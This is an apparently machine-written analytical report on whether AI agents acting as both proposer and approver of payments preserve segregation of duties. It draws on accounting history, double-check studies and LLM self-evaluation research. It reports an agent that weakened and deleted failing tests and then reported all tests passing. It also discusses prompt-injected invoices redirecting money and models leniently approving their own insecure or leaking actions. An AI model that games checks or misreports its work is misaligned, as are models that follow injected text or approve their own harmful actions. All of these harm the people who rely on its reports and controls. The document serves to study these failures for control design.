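# Whether one AI agent acting in two roles defeats segregation of duties

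## What segregation of duties is and what it assumes

Segregation of duties, also known as separation of duties, is the practice of dividing a sensitive process so that no single party can both carry out and approve it. The clerk who enters a payment does not release it, and the programmer who changes a bank's software does not install the change. The practice is much older than computers, and for nearly all of its history the parties were people. In some software, one AI agent (a program that can act in other systems, not only answer questions) now proposes an action and a second AI agent approves it. The people who framed the rule could take for granted several things about the two parties, each of which needs checking when the parties are agents.

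### The four functions

Segregation of duties aims to ensure that no person or group can both commit an error or fraud and hide it in the ordinary course of work, according to *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* (Ferroni, 2022), written for the IT auditors' association ISACA. For example, a cashier who steals cash but cannot change the books leaves a shortfall for someone else to find. If the cashier can also change the books, they may be able to hide it.

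Accountants usually separate four functions. Authorising means approving a transaction. Recording means entering it in the books or preparing the documents that lead to an entry. Custody means holding the asset, whether cash or stock. Reconciling, which Ferroni calls verification, means comparing the records with what actually came in or went out. The basic rule is that each actor performs only one duty. Atlantic Cape Community College's *Segregation of Duties* policy applies this rule to supplier bills. Different people handle purchasing, receiving and accounts payable, and the college pays only when the purchase order, the record of goods received and the payment voucher agree. An employee who invents an invoice therefore still needs a colleague to confirm a delivery that never happened.

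Few organisations keep all four divisions, and they do not need to. *Implementing Segregation of Duties* (Ferroni, 2016) allows one person to handle both custody and recording if someone independent authorises or verifies the result. It also treats duties as conflicting only when they involve the same asset, so two employees may each record the items that the other authorises. In both cases, the person who does the work still must not be the one who checks it. For purchasing, UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)* says that the person who requisitions a purchase should not approve it.

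The initiator proposes or prepares an action, and the approver must consent before it takes effect. Of the four functions, the initiator mostly performs recording and the approver performs authorisation. Ferroni gives the example of a chief executive who holds both roles and can request a purchase and then authorise it with no further control, which makes embezzlement possible.

### From tally sticks to computer accounts

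Rulers seem to have needed segregation of duties before merchants did. *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development* (Anderson, 1976) mentions a division of duties among the Pharaoh's scribes and describes a more elaborate one in Rome, where the Senate controlled revenue and spending, the censors ordered payments and the quaestors handled the money. Imperial China's Three Departments divided drafting, review and execution among them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) borrows their name for a system that restrains AI agents.

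The medieval English Exchequer left the fullest record. The word "control" comes from there, or at least from the same practice. Mepham (1986), in *Accounting control*, derives it from "counter-roll", a duplicate record used to validate the first. Mepham reprints a 1738 account of the procedure. A man paying money in gave it to the Teller, who wrote the sum on a parchment bill and dropped the bill down a pipe into the Tally Court. There a cutter notched the sum into a stick. A clerk who had entered the bill in his own book checked the entry while a colleague read the stick aloud. Other officers then split the stick, gave one half to the payer and kept the other. According to the account, the office that received the money was kept at a distance from the office that recorded the debt to prevent collusion, and the Teller sat away from the Tally Court because the stick was a charge against him.

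The Exchequer's designers cared about where the clerks sat, which records each one made and who would owe the money if the records disagreed, as well as about having enough clerks. In *Internal control, accountability and corporate governance*, Jones (2008) finds that most of today's internal controls already existed in medieval England, with stewardship and personal accountability at their core.

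Commerce later adopted the same practices, along with double-entry bookkeeping, which Anderson traces to Genoa in 1340. According to Hay's *Internal control* (1993), American accountants in 1936 defined "internal check and control" as the measures a company takes to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. In 1949 they broadened the idea to include efficiency and compliance with management's policies.

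In computer security, the rule appears as separation of privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored data that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham in 1973, and give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. Once different holders have the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. The holders may be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so the principle already included programs fifty years before anyone had to decide whether an AI agent could be one of the two holders.

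In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of segregation of duties into computer security with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security had mostly meant keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, and that part of the remedy is to divide the steps of a transaction among different people. The paper prompted several professional and government bodies to sponsor a meeting about it that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Work on AI agents now cites it too. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) begin the literature on separation of duty with Clark and Wilson's paper, then apply the idea to a bank where a case handler requests a payment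 and a payment reviewer approves it, and where either may be a human or an AI.

### Three assumptions

Definitions of the rule mostly specify who, and stop there. Ferroni requires that the actors be "different entities". Nascimento (2026), in *Building Effective Internal Controls*, still speaks of dividing responsibilities "among employees". But two different entities protect a payment only if some further things are true of them. Spelled out, the rule rests on three premises:

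1. Distinctness. The initiator and the approver are different parties, and neither can perform the other's step.
2. Independent judgment. The approver's chance of missing a fault does not rise because the initiator made it.
3. Separate accountability. Each of them is identifiable, has to explain their own decision, and is open to consequences for it.

The second premise is the least familiar, so an example may help. Suppose a clerk gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, and a manager overlooks one fault in ten. If the manager's lapses are unrelated to the clerk's, one payment in a thousand goes out wrong. Now suppose that both of them misread the same badly printed sevens. The manager still overlooks one in ten of all faults, but misses most of the ones this clerk makes. The rate of wrong payments rises towards one in a hundred, the rate with no manager at all. A case that both the initiator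 and the approver get wrong is a shared failure, and the more shared failures there are, the less the second check helps.

Independence therefore comes in degrees. Distinctness seems closer to yes-or-no, though its second half can fail unnoticed, as when a clerk knows the manager's password. Accountability can be partly missing. For example, a log may identify the approver even though nobody requires the approver to explain the decision.

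An employer who hires two people normally satisfies all three premises. The two are distinct individuals with separate logins. They have different memories, habits of attention and money worries, so the second person has a fair chance of noticing an odd figure that the first missed. Each also has their own job and reputation to lose, and either can go to prison without the other. None of this is guaranteed, because colleagues collude, people trained in the same office make the same mistakes, and busy managers sign things unread. But the premises hold together often enough that policy writers can require a second person without spelling out each premise.

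Even in ordinary software, accounts and people do not always match one to one. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability in that system. They use a separate term, "protection group", for a principal that several people use, because the log of a shared account does not show who acted. Their glossary has no entry for the reverse case, in which one party acts through several principals. Among employees, this is a known problem. Ferroni reports that conflicts arise in practice mostly because an administrator gives one individual two conflicting roles while creating or changing an account, and identity-management software can flag the mistake. The software can do this because it has a record of which individual holds each role.

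### Agents, copies and controllers

When AI is involved, the two parties might be models or agents. A model is a trained AI system with one set of weights, the numbers that training has fixed. An agent is a model running with instructions, tools and permissions that let it act in other systems. Jing describes agents as systems that read files, run commands, call other programs and change things on a user's behalf, and points out that when an agent makes a mistake, it has already acted.

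Any number of agents can run from one model. A copy is a separate run of the same model with its own working context, which is the text available to it at that moment. Two copies can have different instructions and documents while their weights are identical.

An agent identity is the account or credential under which a system recognises an agent and records its actions. An administrator can issue two identities to one agent, or let ten agents share one identity. An orchestrator is software, often itself an agent, that starts other agents, instructs them and passes work between them. An agent's controller is the person or system that can set its instructions, choose what information reaches it and set its permissions. An orchestrator may be the controller of the agents it starts, and a person or company may in turn control the orchestrator.

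In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an invoice or an email, so that the agent will follow them. The attack can work because a model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has no sure way to tell them apart.

A designer can use these pieces to satisfy one premise without the others. If one agent has two identities, the accounting system records two names, but a single process makes every judgment. A few lines of code that compare an invoice with a purchase order will not repeat a tired clerk's mistake, but disciplining the code makes no sense. A manager who clicks "approve" on whatever an agent proposes can be held accountable for every payment without having judged any of them.

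Chen and colleagues examined Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by working out how many participants must act together to bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a protected file. In one mode, a human user approves the agent's requests; in another, a reviewing model does. Both modes get the same separation score because in each, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need two participants. The score is a sound measure of whether the participants are distinct. It also partly covers accountability, since Chen and colleagues count a participant only if its contributions are individually attributable. But it doesn't show whether the reviewing model would miss what the agent missed.

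Jing reports that Microsoft guidance recommends using several agents where compliance rules call for a boundary, as in financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Jing also quotes an industry analyst who worries that agents in such designs, unlike humans, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

### A $48,000 payment

One payment is the test case throughout this report. An agent in a company's accounts department reads a supplier's invoice and prepares a payment of $48,000, filling in the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. A second role must approve the payment before the bank sends the money. The approver can open the invoice and the supplier's file before approving it.

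In version A, the agent misreads a $4,800 invoice by misplacing the decimal point. Nobody intended the error, and only the supplier would briefly gain from it.

In version B the amount is right, but someone has deliberately changed the bank details so that the money would go to an account the supplier does not own. The false account number may be in the invoice or the supplier's file, or the agent may have read injected text saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent may have copied everything correctly. Whoever changed the details also has every reason to plan how to get the payment past the approver.

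There are four ways of filling the two roles to test against these payments:

1. One agent in both roles. The agent that prepared the payment goes on, in the same session, to approve it.
2. Two copies of one model. A fresh run, with its own context and perhaps its own instructions, does the approving.
3. Different models under one controller. A second model, possibly from another company, approves, but the same person or system sets the instructions and permissions of both agents.
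4. One person operating both agents. An employee directs the agent that prepares the payment and also the agent that approves it.

Under any of the four, the accounting system's log can contain the same two entries, one for preparing the $48,000 payment and one for approving it.

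## Catching errors and deterring fraud as two separate purposes

Having a second person approve the $48,000 payment protects a company in two ways. The approver may notice something wrong with the payment, and an employee who wants to steal the money has to consider the risk that the approver will catch them. A human manager usually provides some of both protections, which may be why policies on segregation of duties seldom distinguish them. But they work differently, and a pair of AI agents can easily provide one without the other.

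### How each one works

Catching an error that has already been made takes an approver with independent judgment, who makes mistakes on different cases from the initiator. Little else about the approver matters. If a clerk misreads badly printed sevens, an anonymous volunteer with no job to lose could catch those errors, provided the volunteer reads such sevens better than the clerk does.

Deterrence has to work earlier, on someone who is still deciding whether to steal. It traditionally depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) traces this view to the economist Gary Becker. An example with invented figures shows the effect of adding a second person. Suppose an employee could steal the $48,000 alone with a 90 per cent chance of success, and that failure would mean a loss equivalent to $200,000 in wages and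 prison time. The expected gain is $43,200 and the expected loss is $20,000, so an employee who cares only about money goes ahead. Now suppose the theft needs the approver's consent. The approver wants half, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the approver reports the proposal instead of accepting it. The chance of success falls to 67.5 per cent, the employee's expected gain falls to $16,200, and the expected loss rises to $65,000.

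The approver in this example never inspects an invoice. The employee gives up because the theft now requires asking someone who may refuse or report it. It also matters that the approver has something to lose, since a person who risks nothing will probably join in for a small share.

A thief has to recruit the approver only if deceiving the approver is too risky. A manager who signs everything unread doesn't need to be bribed. Deterrence therefore depends to some extent on detection, or at least on the thief's belief that the approver would notice. Catching errors doesn't depend on deterrence in the same way.

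A manager might telephone the supplier whenever its bank details change and otherwise sign whatever the agent has prepared. In version B of the payment, the call exposes the false account. An employee who knew about the calls would have to recruit the manager before attempting this fraud. In version A, only the amount is wrong, so the manager makes no call and the overpayment goes out.

Suppose a second agent replaces the manager and reads the invoice afresh. It may well catch the misplaced decimal point. But if the employee who wants to steal can also edit the second agent's instructions, they can tell it to accept the new bank details and don't need to recruit an accomplice. The second agent then catches honest mistakes but does nothing to deter this employee from fraud.

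### How well people catch each other's mistakes

Some of the best evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where one nurse prepares a dose and another confirms it before the patient receives it. Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what drug or amount to expect. The nurses did this for 36 doses, and for 3,296 (92.5 per cent) they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other something about the answer, such as the name of the drug, before the other had looked.

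A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Among the doses for which policy required a double-check, those that got one had 72 errors per 100, and those that got an incomplete check or none had 71. These rates are high partly because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules counted as an error. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independence would have helped. The study was also observational, and only 231 doses lacked a full second check. Still, the hospital spent about 133 nurse-hours a day on second checks, and the observers found no benefit from the mandatory ones.

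Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses that policy let them give alone, and the error rate was lower for these, at 29 per 100 compared with 37. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion already has a doubt, so the colleague looks in the right place. The doses they chose may also have differed in some way nobody measured.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, compared single checking with double-checking in which two nurses check independently of each other, a comparison the Sydney wards could not provide. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked doses among which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair of nurses used both methods. Single checks caught 66.3 per cent of the planted errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7 per cent.

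That is a gain, but only about half of what two independent checks should achieve. If one nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors and a second independently misses the same share, both should miss about 11 per cent and the pair should catch about 89 per cent. One reason for the shortfall is social loafing, where people make less effort because someone else shares the task. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* gives the trial researchers' estimate of this effect, which is that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. Even with that reduction for both nurses, independent checks would still catch about 84 per cent, so some of the errors were probably hard for both nurses to see.

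Experience made a large difference. Nurses with at least five years of practice caught 63.2 per cent of errors alone and 82.5 per cent with independent double-checking. Less experienced nurses showed no improvement. They caught 73.0 per cent alone and 67.0 per cent with double-checking, a difference that could be due to chance.

Earlier research is also mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found thirteen studies. Only three were of good quality, and one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that a second nurse increased the number of errors caught in a simulated emergency, though many were still missed.

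Second checks can still be useful, but a company should not assume a large benefit just because a second party took part. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a nurse can document a double-check that was not independent, so a record of the check is not enough to show a large benefit either.

An approving agent doesn't get tired or leave the work to a colleague out of laziness, but a designer can prime it very easily. Suppose the first agent passes along a message saying that it has matched a $48,000 payment to the supplier's invoice. The approver now has the wrong figure in front of it before it opens the invoice. A design closer to the hospital's policy would have the approver read the invoice first and record the amount, and only then show it the proposed payment. (Whether two agents would misread the same invoice anyway depends on how much their errors overlap.)

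### A thief with nobody to recruit

The rule's effect on fraud is harder to study, because thieves who aren't caught don't report what they took. But one extreme case shows what can happen when a thief needs no accomplice. Rita Crundwell was comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, and handled all of its finances from 1983 until her arrest in April 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012). In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. Over the next two decades she moved more than $53 million of city money into it and spent the money on herself, much of it on breeding horses.

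On 8 September 2009, for example, Crundwell wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and paid both into a third, the city's Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque from that fund, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. She then forged an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. She used $225,000 of the money to pay for a horse the same day.

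Crundwell had three of the accountants' four functions (authorising, recording and custody). She also prevented anyone else from doing the fourth, reconciling, by collecting the city's mail herself so that other employees never saw the secret account's statements. When she was away, she asked a relative or colleague to set her mail aside.

Dixon did have auditors, and they were separate people with professional reputations at stake. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* reports that Crundwell created 159 fictitious invoices to show them. In the hospital's terms, she had primed the auditors by giving them documents she had written for these transfers. A bank and two accounting firms later agreed to pay $40 million to settle the city's lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *Bank and accountants to pay $40M settlement in city embezzlement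 case*.

The scheme ended because Crundwell took a long holiday. In 2011 she added twelve weeks of unpaid leave to her four weeks of paid leave, and the employee who covered for her asked the bank for all of the city's statements. One was for an account the mayor had never heard of. Finding it seems to have required records that Crundwell had not selected, but no special skill as an investigator.

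A second signature on transfers might have saved Dixon $53 million. But Crundwell was good at deceiving people, and a second signatory who relied on her invoices could have signed for years. One who received the bank statements directly would have been a much more serious obstacle, because Crundwell would have had to bring that person into the scheme.

### When the second person joins in

Schikora's experiment tested what happens when a corrupt deal does need a second person's agreement. The 192 participants played a bribery game for small amounts of real money. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and give nothing back, or keep it and grant a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber, cost the official 4, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity.

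One official decided alone in some sessions, and two decided together in others. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they could not agree after that, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto the deal.

With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47 per cent succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they had to split it. A rough estimate for two officials who each said yes a quarter of the time, without influencing each other, would be about 6 per cent. The officials often disagreed at first, but the deal still went through in 72.6 per cent of those cases with full bribes and in 52.7 per cent with split ones. Their messages may help explain this. Of 132 statements, 56 per cent argued for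 some strategy to earn more over the remaining rounds, while about 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others.

This result suggests that a veto is not enough. But Schikora's second official lacked much of what makes a second person deter fraud. The officials could not report each other. They were anonymous, so they had no job or reputation to lose by agreeing, and a fixed cost of 4 units stood in for the risks of corruption. They also kept the same partner for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build a profitable relationship. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of a veto alone.

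Other experiments have had different results. Companies also use the four-eyes rule to stop their own staff paying bribes, and Siemens stressed it in internal guidelines after its bribery scandal. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch therefore put the second person on the briber's side in *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019). They found that the rule had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, looked at whether letting two officials talk makes the rule less useful and found no significant effect. Together, these results suggest that the rule's effect on bribery depends heavily on details such as whether participants play repeatedly.

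Outside the laboratory, accomplices are common. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
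| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups take more partly because several people working together can get around controls. That seems plausible, although large schemes may also need more people. The figures can't measure how often segregation of duties works, because they leave out employees who considered stealing but were deterred by the presence of a colleague, as well as frauds that nobody discovered.

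In the same data, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees gave 55 per cent of those tips, so their tips exposed roughly one fraud in four. An employee whom a thief tries to recruit is well placed to give such a tip.

### Whom deterrence addresses when an agent initiates

Suppose now that the initiator is an AI agent. It has no debts and no horses. Someone might conclude that deterrence has become unnecessary, for the following reasons:

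1. Fraud requires someone who expects to gain from it.
2. An agent gains nothing from the payments it prepares.
3. When an agent prepares a payment, the agent is the only party that the approver could deter.

The third premise is false, though the first two have some merit. If all three were true, the approver's only remaining job would be to catch errors, and a company could choose an approver for its accuracy alone.

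The first premise holds almost by definition, because ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job "for personal enrichment" through deliberate misuse of the employer's resources. Many of the warning signs its investigators recorded are also consistent with personal gain as a motive: 39 per cent of perpetrators were living beyond their means and 29 per cent had financial difficulties. But people also falsify records because someone has set them a target. In cases of financial statement fraud, 16 per cent of perpetrators were under excessive pressure from within the organisation, compared with 5 per cent across all cases. Such people may hope to keep their jobs or earn a bonus, so the premise still holds, but their immediate aim is to meet the target.

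An agent can have a target too, so the second premise needs care. A manager might tell the agent to clear every outstanding invoice by Friday, when the software won't release a payment until someone has confirmed delivery. An agent that pursued the target hard enough might record a confirmation it never received. It would gain nothing personally, and lawyers could argue about whether this was fraud, but the company would have a false record and might have paid for goods that never arrived. How often a given model would do this has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the fact that it has no bank account. It's also unclear whether a threat would help, since a threat deters an agent only if the agent takes the consequence into account when it acts. To guard against false confirmations by the agent itself, the company should therefore rely mainly on an approver that can detect them.

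The third premise fails because the people around the agent still have motives. In version B, whoever changed the bank details stands to gain $48,000 through the agent, which copies the new account number. The main candidates are an employee and an outsider, and an approver affects them differently.

An employee can be deterred by the risk of losing their job or being arrested. They will also hesitate if the theft needs the consent of a colleague who might report them. Putting an agent in the initiator's role may even increase the need for such a colleague. When a human clerk prepared the payments, an employee who altered the supplier's file had to get past the clerk as well as the approver. The clerk might have remembered the old account or asked an awkward question. Replacing the clerk removes a potential thief, but also someone who might refuse to help or tip off ACFE's investigators.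 Experiments also suggest that some people cheat more readily when they can delegate the cheating to a machine.

An outside attacker is harder to deter because the company can't dismiss them, and prosecution may be unlikely if they are in another country. With human staff, though, an outsider who wants inside help takes a risk by asking for it, because a clerk who turns down a bribe can call the police. Prompt injection lets the attacker avoid asking an employee. If the agent ignores the injected text, there may be no consequence, and the attacker can send another invoice with different wording. A company can reduce this advantage by having the software alert a person to every suspected attempt. But its main protection against the outsider is an approver that detects the changed account, for instance by checking it with the supplier through a telephone number that was on file before the invoice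 arrived.

If agents have no personal stake, an agent acting as approver has one advantage over Schikora's officials, because a share of the money should not tempt it. But it also has nothing to lose, and an employee who controls it can change its instructions or choose what it sees instead of tempting it with a proposal that it might report. In Dixon, the employee who found the secret account took the records to the mayor. An approving agent could do something similar if it sent its suspicions to someone outside the control of the employee who controls the agent, but somebody else would have to set up this reporting and make sure that employee could not switch it off.

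## One agent that initiates and approves in the same session

Suppose the agent that prepared the $48,000 payment is then asked, in the same session, whether the payment should go out. It replies that everything is in order, and the accounting system records an approval. One party has taken both steps, so the arrangement fails the rule's first premise, distinctness, whatever names appear in the log. A company might still hope that the agent will catch some mistakes when asked, since people find errors by rereading their own work.

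### What the approval step inherits

A language model produces its next words from the text already in its context. When the agent is asked to approve the payment, that text includes its instructions, the invoice, its reading of the invoice, any reasoning it wrote down and the finished payment. In version A, the wrong figure of $48,000 may appear in the agent's notes, in a calculation and on the payment form, while the correct figure of $4,800 appears once, on the invoice. The agent has primed itself with the answer and an argument for it, much as the nurses in Sydney primed each other by mentioning the name of a drug.

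In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this problem "context contamination". They built a system that writes mathematical proofs, and found that a session that had written a flawed proof tended to accept it when asked to verify it. They don't report how often this happened, so this is more an engineer's observation than a measurement.

In version B, the context may also contain the attacker's text. If the agent believed a line in the invoice about the supplier's new bank, that line is still there when the agent decides whether to approve the payment. With two employees, a thief has to deceive both or recruit one. Here one deception may be enough for both steps, and the attacker can tailor it to the approval step, for example by adding that the finance department has already confirmed the change. Being asked to approve the payment might prompt the agent to recheck the claim, but nothing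 in the arrangement makes this likely.

The agent also still has its original task when it acts as approver. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent whose job was to repair failing software tests. In one case it replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with a check that almost any value would pass. In another, after several failed repairs, it deleted the test and reported that 100 per cent of the remaining tests had passed. If a manager has told an accounts agent to clear every outstanding invoice by Friday, the last thing it needs to finish is its own approval.

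### The same action in two places

A model may rate its own work highly because the work is good, which makes it hard to measure how much a shared session distorts its judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline condition, the model saw the action in a user message in a new session. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the action and the rating were in a single reply.

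The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) works. For another set, they planted comments in the code telling the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it did. They also used 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and a simulated office in which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

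For the SWE-bench patches, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new session, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition.

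That drop means that the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 in 100 and then 11 in 100. The shared session also raised ratings more for failing patches than for working ones, which matters because an approver's main use is in stopping bad work.

The insecure patches are the closest match to version B, because the model had already followed an attacker's instruction and now had to judge the result. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. The researchers had discarded the cases in which the model ignored the planted comment, so this doesn't mean that attacks succeeded five times as often overall. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a genuine document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Swings in the opposite direction were a fifth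 to a tenth as common.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Where longer reasoning did reduce it, they suspect this was because the extra text made the conversation look less like the one in which the model had written the code.

The bias arose when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done, not simply from information about who wrote it. When the researchers told a model in a new session that it had written a patch, its average score out of ten was typically within half a point of the score it gave when they credited another model or nobody.

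Other experiments have found larger effects from labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The models scored sets labelled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than sets labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. That difference is about 5 to 10 per cent of the scale, compared with roughly 5 per cent for Khullar and colleagues. Labels probably have more influence on ratings of story ingredients than on checks of an invoice, because story ingredients have no correct answer.

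In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When advice from a supposed second model contradicted the first choice, these figures rose to 39.2 and 85.0 per cent respectively. The gap disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model. So it may sometimes help to tell an agent, inside the session, that its work is someone else's. But this was a quiz with two options, and an accounts agent's context would be full of evidence that it had done the work itself.

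The bias that Khullar and colleagues found is easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a format that presented them as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A company that tests its approving agent on old payments prepared by people or by another model could therefore get excellent results, then worse ones when the agent judges payments it has just prepared.

The experiments used short, simple conversations, and the bias did not appear for every model in every setting. The newest of the ten models date from August 2025, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones. It also needs no bad intent, since Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that these models were scheming. They say the failures are relatively easy to avoid by moving the action into a new context, at the price of losing some convenience and the savings from reusing computation.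 (A model in a new session may still have some preference for its own writing, which is a separate problem.)

### When a second look helps

Researchers were at first hopeful that a model could improve its answer by reviewing it. Reflexion, a 2023 method, had a model write notes on a failed attempt and use them in the next one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, describes how researchers became less optimistic after a widely cited finding that self-correction without outside feedback did not reliably improve reasoning and could make it worse.

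*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether such failures come from ignorance. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own reply. Tsui calls this the "self-correction blind spot", and measures it as the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that corrected 80 out of 100 errors in the user's message, but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models must often have had the knowledge they needed.

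Tsui warns against treating the 64.5 per cent figure as the rate at which models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because he planted the errors. When he presented errors that models had made naturally as if they came from outside, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A company that has the model check a payment outside the session in which the agent prepared it can therefore still expect the model to miss some errors.

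Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. This need not conflict with the finding that longer reasoning doesn't cure self-attribution bias, because Tsui tested whether a model corrects an error while it is still writing, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on finished work. Approving a payment is a verdict, so Tsui's result gives me little reassurance.

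*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90 per cent of their further reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. Many of the first answers were correct, so confirming them was appropriate, but reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

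Some evidence is more encouraging. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then compared reviews on a score that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its complaints are real. A review in a new session scored 28.6 per cent and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7 per cent. Song first reported a larger advantage for new sessions but withdrew that claim after rechecking the records. However, Song added the errors after the model had finished writing, so the original session contained no reasoning in their favour. When an agent misreads an invoice while working, its session may contain plenty of reasoning that supports the mistake.

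How well an agent corrects its own work also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that revised their answers without outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions must satisfy a list of explicit conditions, revision removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning questions the gains were generally smaller, and one model changed 13.25 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. Checking that a payment matches the amount on an invoice looks more like the logic puzzles, if the agent rereads the invoice instead of relying on its notes.

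Training can also make a model a stricter judge of itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. After they rewarded the model for admitting errors, its scores became good enough to pick out its better proofs. A model need not be lenient when it judges its own work in the same session, but a company would need to test whether training on proofs carries over to approving invoices.

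### Checking against the purchase order

A defender of the single agent could reply that the agent doesn't need independent judgment if it has independent evidence. Someone else wrote the $4,800 purchase order before the invoice arrived, so an agent that opens the order will see a figure that its own misreading could not have produced.

This is a good argument for opening the purchase order, but a weaker one for letting the same agent approve. Most of the benefit comes from the document, and a fixed rule that compares the two amounts could provide that benefit without an agent. The agent adds something only when someone has to choose the evidence or interpret a mismatch, and its earlier mistake can affect both judgments.

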